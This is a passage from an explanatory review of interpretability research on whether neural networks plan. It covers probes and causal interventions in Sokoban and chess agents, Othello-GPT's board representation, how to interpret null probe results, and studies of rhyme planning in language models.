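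Bush and colleagues studied another agent of this design in three steps. First, they trained one kind of probe to predict the next box push and another to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto each square. The possible outputs of both were the four directions and "never". Each probe took only the 32 activations at a single square as input and had just 160 parameters, so it had little capacity to solve the puzzle itself. The probes performed far better than probes trained on the raw board. Adding the neighbouring squares' activations hardly helped, which indicated that the agent stores this information square by square.

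In the second step, Bush and colleagues drew the decoded directions on the board as arrows and watched them change. The arrows formed connected routes that grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often several at once. In some levels the agent appeared to start on an obvious route, drop it when it proved impossible, and build a longer one. When the agent was made to wait for five turns, the arrows predicted its later actions more accurately. Bush and colleagues thought this resembled a parallel form of bidirectional search, which works from the start and the goal at the same time. This step relied mostly on people interpreting examples.

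The third step was a causal test. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally took the short one. They added the probe's "never" direction to the activations along the short route. At the entrance to the long route, they added the direction for its first step. They counted a trial as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the test with directions from untrained, random probes.

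| Success rate | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The agent followed the edited plans, so it is hard to argue that the probes had merely picked up a correlation. But the probes don't show how the agent builds a plan or chooses between two plans.

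### How the Sokoban network builds a plan

*Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how the agent from the 2024 study plans. The agent's three layers contain 96 channels, each of which holds one number for every square of the board. The researchers inspected every channel and found that 59 of them, which they call path channels, carry the plan. For example, a high number on a square in a "box down" channel means that the agent plans to push a box down from there. Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and others moves up to about fifty steps away. This lets the network plan to push one box right across a square now and another box down across the same square later.

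The network builds its plans with kernels, small grids of weights that it applies at every square so that each square can draw on its neighbours. The process has four parts, which overlap in time:

1. The network starts short path segments at the boxes, the targets and the agent.
2. Extension kernels copy a high activation from one square to the next in the same direction, while weaker kernels start turns. Segments grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they meet.
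3. If a segment runs into a wall, the activation there becomes negative. The same kernels carry the negative values back along the segment, which weakens it and lets another route grow.
4. Where two directions compete on one square, their channels suppress each other until the stronger one wins.

The researchers tested these mechanisms by interfering with them. When they cut the connections through which "down" and "right" suppress each other, both routes stayed active. When they forced the negative activations at a wall to be positive, the network planned a route through the wall. Across 512 levels, forcing the activations to be positive prevented the pruning in 85% of cases in the long-term channels but only 49% in the short-term channels, where other mechanisms also produce negative values. When the researchers erased what the path channels had carried over from earlier turns, the agent's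 success rate fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels.

A textbook search program represents each complete situation it might reach, works out the consequences of each action from there, evaluates the resulting plans, and picks the best. The Sokoban network does something similar, but it plans for each box separately and doesn't represent a whole future board. Its plan is a trail of activations spread over many squares and all three layers. Parts of the trail can contradict one another until mutual suppression resolves the conflict.

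The network uses the strength of a path's activations as the measure of its value, rather than calculating a separate value for each finished plan. These activations don't get weaker as a path gets longer, even though the agent lost 0.1 points of reward for every step during training. The network usually chooses short routes because their two ends meet sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues confirmed this explanation by starting the network with two partly built routes, one of length 13 and one of length 7, each missing its last two squares. The network chose the longer route.

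This network searches, by the definition used so far, because it develops several candidate routes and selects among them. In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues also call it a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer. That claim is more debatable, because the 2019 definition of a mesa-optimizer requires an objective explicitly represented within the system, and this network's preference for short routes exists only in how its routes grow. One could reply that the path activations are explicit enough, since they determine which route the network selects.

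The explanation is also incomplete. The researchers could not label 21 of the channels, and they cannot explain what determines when the network switches from one box to another. But they found the same main mechanisms in four more networks trained from different random starting points, so the algorithm is probably not specific to one training run.

### How each study could have found nothing

All of these studies depended on choices the researchers could easily have made differently, and in several cases their own results show what would have happened if they had.

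The results for Leela depended heavily on the choice of puzzles. In 83% of the puzzles that Jenner and colleagues kept, compared with 47% before filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. When the reply lands elsewhere, the effects are generally much weaker, and zeroing the crucial weight in L12H12 has less effect than zeroing the other 4,095. Cruz divided the three-move puzzles more finely and found that no attention head stands out when the first two moves land on different squares. A team that studied only those puzzles would have had little reason to single out L12H12.

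Cruz's evidence for the fifth move is just as sensitive to the choice of position. The move's landing square has a strong effect if the opponent has just captured the piece the player moved, but almost none if the player is recapturing on the square where the opponent just landed. Sandmann and colleagues could find forgotten solutions only because they looked at puzzles that Leela gets wrong. Bush and colleagues needed Sokoban levels with two workable routes, because an agent with only one route could not have shown that it would follow a different plan.

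The results also depended on where researchers looked. Leela seems to store future moves at the squares where pieces land. When Cruz patched the squares they start from, an equally natural guess, the effect was negligible. The layer matters too, because the third move's landing square loses its importance after layer 12. If Sandmann and colleagues had looked only at Leela's final move, they would have seen no trace of the correct choice in many puzzles. In the agent that Bush and colleagues studied, the evidence that box plans affect behaviour is convincing in layer 3, where the success rate was 81%, compared with 4% for the random baseline. In layer 1 the rates were 56% and 32%, and the baseline varied widely between runs. In the other Sokoban network, the channels are offset from the board by up to two squares in each direction, so Taufeeque and colleagues had to correct for the shift to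 match activations to the moves they represent.

The concept to look for is the hardest choice to get right in advance. One reasonable test for look-ahead in a chess network is to patch the squares where the opponent's replies land. In Leela, this test shows no significant direct role for replies that land on squares of their own. Yet Cruz's probes can read information about the replies from Leela's activations, so a researcher who used only patching might have concluded that Leela ignores the opponent. Similarly, Bush and colleagues could have missed the Sokoban agent's plans if they had looked for a list of upcoming moves stored in one place, because the agent spreads its plan across the squares of the board.

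In one case, a wrong guess about the concept produced a null result. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues used probes to find a plan that controlled the agent's actions, and saw it change from one route to another. But they could not find several plans represented at once, or any values that might be used to choose between them. They trained probes to read the agent's overall estimate of its future reward, then checked by eye whether the readings on individual squares matched the values of different plans. They saw no match and concluded that their internal evidence gave very little support for search, even though the agent's behaviour strongly suggested it. A year later, the channel-by-channel analysis found competing routes in the same network, and the strength of their activations determined which one remained.

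## What it means when a probe finds nothing

Deciding how much weight to give a null result like the one in the 2024 Sokoban study requires knowing exactly what a probe tests.

A linear probe's weighted sums of the activations $h$ at one layer and position can be written together as

$$\hat{p}(y \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b).$$

Here $y$ is the label researchers want to read. For each possible label, $W$ holds a set of weights and $b$ holds a constant. Researchers fit $W$ and $b$ to $N$ labelled examples and then test the probe on new ones.

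If the probe does no better than guessing, the researchers know that no weighted sum they could fit with $N$ examples predicted this label from the activations at this layer and position, on inputs like these. The network might still represent a plan in a form that a weighted sum can't extract, at another layer or position, or only on inputs missing from the data. It might represent a quantity similar to the labelled one but not identical, or the plan might consist of concepts that nobody thought to label. There might also have been too few examples to fit a probe that works.

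### Information a probe can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to whoever is trying to use it. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be a family of predictors, such as all linear probes. The information about $Y$ that this family can get from $X$ is

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X), \qquad H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[x](y)\right].$$

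$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$ is the lowest average surprise about $Y$ that any function in the family can achieve given $X$, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing)$ is the same quantity without $X$. If the family contains every possible function, the difference between the two is the ordinary (Shannon) mutual information.

"A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints" gives the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages contain full information about the opponent's plans, but a reader who can't break the code can use almost none of it. Decrypting them makes much more of that information usable without adding any Shannon information. A network's layers can also make information in its activations easier to extract. Layer 5 may make information linearly readable that no linear probe could read in layer 4, so a null result in layer 4 doesn't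 show that the information was missing there or that later layers couldn't use it.

### A plan stored as two bits

A linear probe can fail completely even in a very small example. Suppose the activations contain two independent bits, $a$ and $b$, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The agent will later turn left if the bits differ and right if they match. The target is therefore their parity, $y$, which equals 1 when exactly one of them is 1.

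With only two possible answers, the linear probe becomes a logistic probe, $\hat{p} = \sigma(w_1 a + w_2 b + c)$, which predicts "left" when the sum in brackets is positive. To be right in all four cases, it would need

$$c < 0, \qquad w_1 + c > 0, \qquad w_2 + c > 0, \qquad w_1 + w_2 + c < 0.$$

Adding the two middle conditions gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2c > 0$, but adding the outer two gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2c < 0$, so no weights can satisfy both.

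A linear probe with the right weights would get three of the four cases right, but the average loss is lowest when $w_1$, $w_2$ and $c$ are all zero, so training produces a probe that outputs 50% every time. The linear family's usable information is exactly 0 bits, and more data won't raise it, even though the activations completely determine the turn.

A non-linear probe with two hidden units has no trouble:

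$$y = \max(0,\, a + b) - 2\max(0,\, a + b - 1).$$

The XOR of two bits, $a$ and $b$, is 0 when they match and 1 when they differ. A linear probe can predict it if one bit is held fixed, because the target is $b$ whenever $a = 0$ and $1 - b$ whenever $a = 1$. A probe trained only on cases with $a = 0$ would be right on all of those cases and wrong on all the others.

### The board that looked non-linear

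Nearly the same problem arose in a real network. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on 20 million random games of Othello. Players of Othello place black and white discs on an 8×8 board and flip any opposing discs they trap in a line. The network's training data contained only lists of moves, from which it learned to predict legal next moves. Its top choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time, which is hard to achieve without keeping track of the board.

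Li and colleagues trained probes to say whether each square of the board was black, white or empty. The linear probes' error rate never fell below 20%, compared with about 27% at best on an untrained network. A probe with one hidden layer reached an error rate of 1.7%. Li and colleagues concluded that if the network represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form. When they used the non-linear probe to edit the activations, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board.

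In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Neel Nanda reports that the representation is linear after all, but the network codes each square as "mine" or "yours" for the player about to move. This makes sense for a network that plays both sides, because the rules are the same for both colours. A square is black if it is "mine" and black is to move, or "yours" and white is to move. "Black" is therefore the parity of two things the network represents, and the code for a piece switches between "mine" and "yours" every turn. Nanda calls this "a pathological example for linear probes". A linear probe he trained only on one colour's moves was nearly perfect, and it transferred fairly well to the other colour's moves once he flipped its output.

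*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) compares the codings directly. Its figure for the original linear probe is slightly lower than Li and colleagues reported.

| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy in any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Non-linear | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

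They also checked that the network uses this code. They added the "mine" or "yours" direction for one square to the activations and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 without the edit to 0.10 with it. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) independently found the same code, even in a one-layer version of the network.

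The non-linear probe found the board even with the wrong labels, but this is limited reassurance because those labels differed only slightly from the right variable. Nanda found the right variable by looking at individual neurons rather than by probing. He noticed that some neurons fired on every other move, and that one of them responded to a pattern of colours on odd moves and to the reverse pattern on even moves. Before this result was known, specialists had disagreed about whether the representation was truly non-linear.

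Li and colleagues also had good reason to keep looking when a linear probe failed. A program can compute the true board for any list of moves, and the network's near-perfect play made it very likely that the board was represented somewhere. People looking for planning usually lack such evidence. When a probe finds no plan in a network that performs well, the network may simply be using good heuristics, so its performance doesn't show that the search should continue.

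### Wrong place, wrong inputs, too few examples

A probe trained on the right label still fails if it is applied to the wrong part of the network, as the results for Leela showed. In Othello-GPT, linear probes recover the board state with over 99% accuracy from the end of layer four onwards, according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025).

The choice of inputs matters because a network can use different procedures in different situations. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of an Othello game, the network sometimes works out the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probes can read the whole board. This becomes more common towards the end of the game. They suggest that the network may have simpler shortcuts for a nearly full board, where most empty squares are legal moves anyway. Editing the board representation still changed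 its predictions in those positions, so it seems to use both the shortcuts and the board representation. If a data set consists mostly of positions with such shortcuts, researchers could miss any planning the network does in the others.

It is easier to say something exact about the number of examples. Xu and colleagues prove that the estimate $\hat{I}_{\mathcal{V}}$ from $N$ examples is close to the true usable information. With probability at least $1 - 2\delta$,

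$$\left| I_{\mathcal{V}} - \hat{I}_{\mathcal{V}} \right| \le 4\mathfrak{R}_N + 2B\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\delta)}{N}}.$$

$\mathfrak{R}_N$ measures how easily the family can fit random noise in $N$ examples, so it is larger for more flexible probes. $B$ limits how extreme the probes' log probabilities can be. If $B = 5$ and $\delta = 0.025$, which gives 95% confidence, the last term alone is 0.27 with 10,000 examples, while a yes-or-no answer contains at most 0.69 in the same units. An estimate of zero would then rule out very little. With a million examples, the term falls to 0.027.

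This is a worst-case bound, and the error will usually be smaller. A null result from a well-run experiment can still establish an upper limit on how much information a given family of probes can extract from given activations on given inputs. The guarantee also assumes that training finds the best probe in the family. That is realistic for linear probes, whose training problem has no misleading local optima, but less certain for non-linear ones.

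### Reading text before the model writes it

Several groups have tried to read a language model's upcoming text from its activations. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tried to use GPT-J-6B's activations at a single token to predict what the 28-layer model would write up to four tokens ahead. For instance, after "Madison Square Garden is located in", the activations at "in" should give "York" as well as "New".

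In Future Lens, linear probes predicted the token after next only modestly better than a baseline that guesses each token from the one before it, which was right 20.1% of the time. Future Lens then used the model itself as the decoder, transplanting the activations into a run on an unrelated prompt, such as a request to say more about something, and looking at what the model wrote. Ordinary prompts gave poor results, but the information might have been present and less prominent, so Future Lens trained an artificial prompt to bring it out. Accuracy rose to more than 48%. It peaked in the middle layers, whereas accuracy for the very next token peaked in the last layer.

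The linear probe results alone would lead one to greatly underestimate how well one token's activations predict later text. But part of the improvement may come from the decoder. When it predicted "York", it had already received "New" along with the transplanted activations, and GPT-J has learned a lot about which words follow "New". The activations might have supplied only the general context, with the decoder predicting the rest. The 48% figure is good evidence that the activations help predict later words, but much weaker evidence that the model had already chosen those words.

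Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (*Parascopes*, 2025) looked for plans on a larger scale in Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model. They count a model as planning at some scale if its activations reveal content at that scale before the model writes it. This is weaker than the definition of internal planning used so far, because the model need not use the information. They say that a complex probe might infer plans that aren't there, and that a negative result wouldn't rule out plans their methods can't decode.

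One study tried to reconstruct a paragraph from a model's activations at the blank line before it. The first method transplanted the activations into a copy of the model with no other text and let it write. The second used a linear map to convert the activations into the format of a separate system that turns lists of numbers back into text. The linear map's paragraph was at least in a related field in 76% of cases, compared with 4% for a model that had no information. But only 3% of its paragraphs matched the real one in moderate detail, compared with 15% for the transplant method and 17% when the model was shown the first five tokens of the real paragraph.

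Decoding an outline of the whole document from the end of the prompt recovered even less. The topic was often roughly right, but only 24% of the decoded outlines shared even minimal detail with the real ones. For a text about *Homo floresiensis*, an extinct human species, the decoder produced an outline about small dinosaurs. The prompts had already given the title and the topics to cover, so even the matching topics are little evidence of a plan.

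Pochinkov and colleagues offer two explanations: the model doesn't plan at this scale, or a linear probe can't read the plan. They lean towards the first, partly because of an experiment on another model, Gemma 2 9B. The text they decoded just before a paragraph break had almost nothing to do with the next paragraph (an average similarity of 0.12), but at the break itself the similarity rose to 0.48. This suggests that the model selects the next paragraph's content late. However, a transformer can access its prompt at any point, so if the prompt names the next topic, as it did in another of their experiments, the model doesn't need to carry that topic through the current paragraph. They also note that a plan may be spread over many tokens, and reading one token at a time would miss it. They partly checked for non-linear encoding by trying a probe with a hidden layer for the next paragraph,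 and it did no better than the linear one.

### Plans that nobody labelled

Sharkey and colleagues point out that researchers must define a concept precisely enough to build a good data set before they can train a probe for it. Researchers can get around this requirement by decoding whole imagined situations from the network and seeing what appears. Those who tried this assumed that a network stores imagined situations in the same format as its input. They trained a decoder to turn the input's encoding back into a picture of the board, then applied it to activations deeper in the network.

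The first experiment used the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. In a network trained to count the living cells several steps ahead, the decoder recovered the steps in between fairly well, with average correlations of 0.73 to 0.93 depending on the set-up. In an AlphaZero-type chess network, the same method mostly produced the current position with pieces added or missing, apparently at random. It sometimes showed a legal queen move, but not consistently.

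The researchers didn't conclude that the chess network never searches, because they thought it more likely that networks plan in more abstract terms than they use for their inputs. A person planning a day thinks "drive to work" without listing every street on the way, and a chess network might represent something like "attack the kingside" without placing every piece. Their decoder could not have detected such a plan. Later findings in other networks give some support to this concern. Leela's look-ahead appears on the few squares that matter to a line of play, and the Sokoban network plans without ever representing a whole future board.

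### When the probe does the work

More powerful probes can reduce false nulls, but they can also find things the network never computed. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) points out that if the activations preserve the whole input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them. For example, a chess network that plays entirely by pattern recognition still has to take in the board. If its activations preserve the board, a probe capable of playing chess well could use them to predict the next five moves, even though the network hadn't planned them.

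Hewitt and Liang tested how much a probe could learn by memorizing, using ELMo, an early language model. The probe's main task was to label each word in a sentence as a noun, verb and so on. They compared this with a **control task**, in which each word in the vocabulary is assigned a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. The probe can succeed at the control task only by memorizing the labels. Its selectivity is its score on the main task minus its score on the control task.

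| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large non-linear probe is only 0.1 points better than the linear one on the real task, and it can memorize nearly all of the random labels. Its high score is therefore weak evidence that ELMo encodes the information, because the probe may have learned the task itself. But low selectivity isn't evidence that the network lacks the information. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says that low selectivity leaves researchers unable to tell which explanation is right.

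A probe's high score on a control task may be partly due to the activations, which can make even random labels easy to learn, for example by identifying each word clearly. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that looked unselective because it scored 74% on random labels, although other experiments suggested it was selective. A control also has to account for any shortcut the probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would work when patched into another run. Early activations worked more often than late ones, so a probe could do well just by recognizing the position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position, and all 50 real probes in the main analysis still did better than the controls.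 Probes for a rhyme or any other upcoming word also need controls for such shortcuts.

The other common check, a comparison with a network that has random weights, can even produce a false null. With a linear probe, ELMo's second layer scored 96.6% on the grammar task and an untrained version of the network scored 96.3%. The second layer's selectivity was much higher, at 31.4 against 20.6, which suggests that it had learned something about grammar that the accuracy comparison missed. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the untrained network relied on recognizing individual words, which was harder to do in ELMo's second layer.

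### The trade-off for anyone seeking absence

Control tasks are a good reason to prefer simple probes when trying to show that a network plans. A simple probe that succeeds has probably found something the network computed, and researchers can then test whether the network uses it. But simple probes are a poor choice for showing that a network doesn't plan, because they can't read many encodings. Hewitt and Liang saw this on a harder grammar task, where the most flexible probe scored 93.9% and the restricted one 89.0%. They thought the restricted probe couldn't read some of the information about sentence structure.

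A very flexible probe, at the other extreme, doesn't work either, because it can work out the future for itself. It might report planning in 99% of networks that plan and 95% of those that don't (again, illustrative numbers). Among 100 networks of each kind, six would give null results, one of them a planner. A null result would be useful, since it lowers the probability of planning from 50% to about 17%, but it's rare, and a positive result raises the probability only to 51%.

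One can try to subtract the probe's own computation. *Conditional probing* (2021) trains one probe on a baseline and another on the baseline plus the activations, and measures how much the activations improve the prediction. With the raw chess board as the baseline, the difference would show how much of the future the network had already worked out. But this fails for very powerful probes too. If a probe can find the best line from the board alone, the activations add nothing, whether or not the network has planned that line.

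A probe for planning should be too weak to make a plan but strong enough to read one. The small Sokoban probes seem to have met both conditions, because the agent happened to store its plan in a simple code. A suitable probe may not exist for every network, since a network could store a plan in a form that is about as hard to decode as the original problem is to solve. This seems unlikely to me in general, because the network's own later layers have to use the plan with the limited computation they have left. This suggests that a probe should be roughly as powerful as the layers after the one it reads.

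### When a null result is informative

A null result is most informative when the same probe has already detected plans in networks with the same architecture and a related task. An easier check is to test whether the probe can decode a comparable quantity, such as the current board, from the same activations. If it can, the layer, data and training procedure were adequate for decoding at least one quantity of similar size.

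Researchers should also try to overturn a null result. They can probe every layer, combine several positions, add examples until the score stops changing, and repeat the test with other codings of the same variable. The Othello case is a good reason to include codings relative to whoever is about to act. The inputs should include cases where planning would clearly help, since planning helps little when the next step is obvious.

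By these standards, the chess decoder's null result is weak evidence. The decoder had worked before, but only in the Game of Life, where the intermediate states have the same format as the input and the researchers had trained the network in a way that encouraged this. That success didn't test whether the decoder could find an abstract plan. The failure to find outlines in Llama 3.2 3B is somewhat better evidence, because a very similar linear map had recovered the topics of upcoming paragraphs in the same model. This failure makes it less likely that this small model stores a detailed, linearly readable outline at the end of its prompt. It is much weaker evidence about outlines spread over many tokens, and almost no evidence about what a larger model does.

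## Conflicting verdicts on planning in rhyming poems

A rhyming couplet, two lines of verse that end in the same sound, gives researchers something much more specific to look for inside a model than a document outline does. The first line sets the rhyme, the model doesn't need it until the end of the second line, and researchers can check the result with a pronouncing dictionary. Several groups have used couplets to test language models for planning, and their verdicts range from no planning in one small model to planning in every model tested.

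### "Rabbit" or "habit"

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers traced the computation with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can contribute to several later layers. Features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", were active on the newline token after the first line, before the model had written any of the second.

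Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the newline made "habit" a much more likely ending. It also changed the words leading up to the ending, removing the comparison that began with "like" and calling the hunger "a powerful habit". The model was therefore planning both forward and backward, in the sense Hanna and Ameisen later gave those terms. The researchers also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the corresponding word in 70% of cases. When they tried the intervention at different tokens in the carrot poem, it had an effect only at the newline.

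This is strong evidence that Haiku sometimes plans, but the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They could not tell whether their transcoder missed the features in the other half or the model doesn't always plan. So even in the model with the best-known evidence of planning, nobody knows how many of the method's null results are misses.

People outside Anthropic can't repeat the experiment because neither the model nor the transcoder is public. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar result in a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. It introduces a method that turns activations into readable text, and on a simple couplet the text indicated that the model was planning to end with "rabbit". On its own, such a reading is closer to a probe's result than to an intervention. Researchers testing other models had to use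 open ones, and each group chose its own definition of a plan.

### A planned word or a planned sound

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* describes a test of the same couplet on Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google with about two billion parameters. The researchers looked for features that met two criteria:

- **Future-token encoding:** the feature's direction promotes a word that the model will write later. The word has to be among the top few when the researchers run that direction through the network's output stage.
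- **Precursor influence:** subtracting the direction at an earlier position changes the next word, changes at least one word on the way to the later one, and removes the later word from the text.

Gemma finished the couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The researchers checked every prediction before the final word and found no feature that met both criteria. Features promoting "habit" affected the output only at the last step, so they concluded that the model had improvised.

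The method can find plans in this model. When Gemma wrote code to sort a list of pairs by their second element, a feature for the "1" in `x[1]` influenced its choice of a comma several tokens earlier. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead and never wrote the "1". This is a useful positive control, but it only covers plans for a particular token. One of the researchers' stated working assumptions is that a plan will appear as features that promote the planned token. When they inspected the circuit behind "habit" by hand, they found one group of features for sounds such as "et" and another for compulsion, as in "had to grab". If a model carried the sound forward and picked the word at the end, its sound features could fail the first criterion, and the method would still classify the behavior as improvisation.

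In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) count a model as planning forward if its representations at earlier positions encode any property of a later word, including its rhyme sound. They define backward planning much as Hanna and Ameisen do. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, counting base and instruction-tuned versions separately.

To redirect a model from one family of rhymes to another, they added a steering vector

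$$s = 1.5\,(\bar{x}_{\text{new}} - \bar{x}_{\text{old}})$$

to the activations at a single token. Here $\bar{x}_{\text{new}}$ and $\bar{x}_{\text{old}}$ are the average activations at that layer and position over 85 first lines from each family. For example, Gemma 2 9B followed a first line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

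For each of 20 pairs of rhyme families, Maar and colleagues generated 1,000 steered couplets per model. Most models produced the rhyme they were steered toward about as often as they had produced the natural one without steering. Two models that rhyme poorly, the base versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, did so substantially less often. The researchers chose the layer and position where steering had the most effect, so these rates are close to the highest this intervention can achieve. Maar and colleagues concluded that implicit planning is universal in models with at least one billion parameters.

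Steering was less successful with individual words. Trying to make a line end in "light" rather than "night", or the reverse, changed the probability of either word by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B. Both models plan a sound much more strongly than a word, at least as far as steering can detect. A researcher who looked only for planned words could easily have underestimated how much the models plan.

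### Writing towards the rhyme

It is harder to show that a model chooses the middle of the line to suit its ending. Maar and colleagues tested this by removing the first line and the last word, then having the model supply the missing last word. One of their lines was "And stood for years, enduring every trick", written to rhyme with "brick". If the model had chosen the earlier words to lead to the rhyme, then a model given only "And stood for years, enduring every" should choose an "-ick" word more often than chance. All 23 models passed this test. When the lines had been written under steering, the models chose words with the new rhyme at close to the usual rate, so the steering had changed more than the last word.

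Hanna and Ameisen reached a more negative verdict on planning in couplets. They studied five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on 985 first lines. The largest model produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time. In the larger models, transcoder features showed a circuit that acts mostly near the end of the second line. The models begin that line with little planning. Features that mark the approaching line ending then make them attend back to the end of the first line, and they copy the rhyme's sound from there.

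They then suppressed the original rhyme's features at the end of the first line and strengthened those of another rhyme. The 8B and 14B models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is moderate evidence of forward planning. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from the line written with steering and from the line written without it, then steered the model towards the new rhyme while it filled in the missing word. The model was equally likely to produce the new rhyme in both cases, so the earlier words in the steered line had apparently not been chosen to lead up to it.

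These two tests of backward planning differ in ways that probably matter. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the steering, which left the middle of the line as the only clue to the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering towards the new rhyme, which could hide a small contribution from the wording. They also found the rhyme features with a rule that, by their own account, caught only a moderate share of them, so their intervention may have left part of the original plan in place. Both differences make Hanna and Ameisen's test less sensitive. But a model can pass Maar and colleagues' test with very little foresight. If it copies the rhyme's sound two or three words before the end, those words may be enough to reveal the rhyme.

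Hanna and Ameisen saw some signs of such short plans. In a small minority of couplets, a feature for a word like "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". When they added such features to ordinary stories, the models often wrote the word, but only a small share of the results were also coherent and adapted to fit it, though this share grew with model size. The two papers may therefore disagree more about how much preparation counts as planning than about what Qwen3 does.

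The same Qwen3 models gave much clearer evidence of planning on a smaller task. Hanna and Ameisen asked them to choose between "a" and "an" before a noun they had not yet written, as in the "accountant" example. The 14B model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, while the 0.6B and 1.7B models always chose "a". Setting the features for the planned noun to zero made the correct "an" less likely. Multiplying those features by five made "an" much more likely in cases the model had got wrong, while multiplying random features did not help.

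Even the 4B and 8B models, which often chose the wrong article, had planning features that could correct the choice when strengthened. Their mistakes would have been poor evidence that they had no planning mechanism. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn planning piecemeal, starting where it most improves their predictions, and articles are far more common than couplets. If they are right, a null result on one kind of text is weak evidence about whether the same model plans on another.

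### The last word or the line break

Maar and colleagues could change the rhyme in all 23 models by steering at the last word of the first line. It is debatable whether this shows a plan, because steering there from "-ick" to "-ain" is a bit like replacing "brick" with "pain" in the prompt. Steering would also change the rhyme in a model that selected it only at the end of the second line, based on the last word of the first.

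An effect at the newline is better evidence of planning, because a line break has no sound of its own. The model must have moved information about the rhyme there before starting the second line. Maar and colleagues found a pronounced effect at the newline only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

Ma and Rui (2026) built *Where's the Plan?* around this difference. They tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They define a position as having a planning-compatible representation if a probe can read the coming rhyme word there substantially better than at other positions. They define it as a causally active planning site if swapping in activations from a poem with a different rhyme substantially redirects the output towards that poem's rhyme.

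For the first definition, they trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets and tested them on 200 more. As a control, they trained probes on ordinary text to measure how far ahead such probes can usually predict. Accuracy there fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens ahead it was no better than guessing from word frequencies. The rhyme word comes eight tokens after the newline on average, yet the probes at the newline predicted it far better than that. The result is therefore unlikely to reflect something probes can read from any text.

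Accuracy was also higher at the newline than at the first word of the second line. The difference grew with model size, from 0.11 in Gemma 3 1B to 0.38 in Gemma 3 27B. It was also clear in the largest Qwen3 and Llama 3 models, but in models from those families with up to 8 billion parameters, it could have been zero. From these results alone, a reader would probably conclude that large models of all three families plan their rhymes at the line break.

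Activation patching gave a different result. Ma and Rui used five pairs of prompts whose first lines ended in different rhymes, such as "fright" and "fear", and generated 20 completions per pair. In Gemma 3 27B, patching the newline in layer 33 produced the other poem's rhyme 63% of the time (95% interval 48% to 78%). The effect of patching the last word dropped sharply around layer 30, as the newline's effect rose. In every other model, the rhyme continued to depend on the last word. When Ma and Rui patched the newline in all layers at once, the rate was 67% in Gemma 3 27B and at most 7% in the others.

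This test therefore gave no sign that the models used most of the information behind the probes' success at the newline. Ma and Rui suggest that the newline attends strongly to the word before it and picks up its sound, but that nothing later uses that copy. Their patching test measured only the final rhyme. The prompts they list already contain the opening of the second line, such as "and hoped that", so the 63% is evidence of forward planning but doesn't show whether the model wrote towards the rhyme.

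### Five heads that do nothing one at a time

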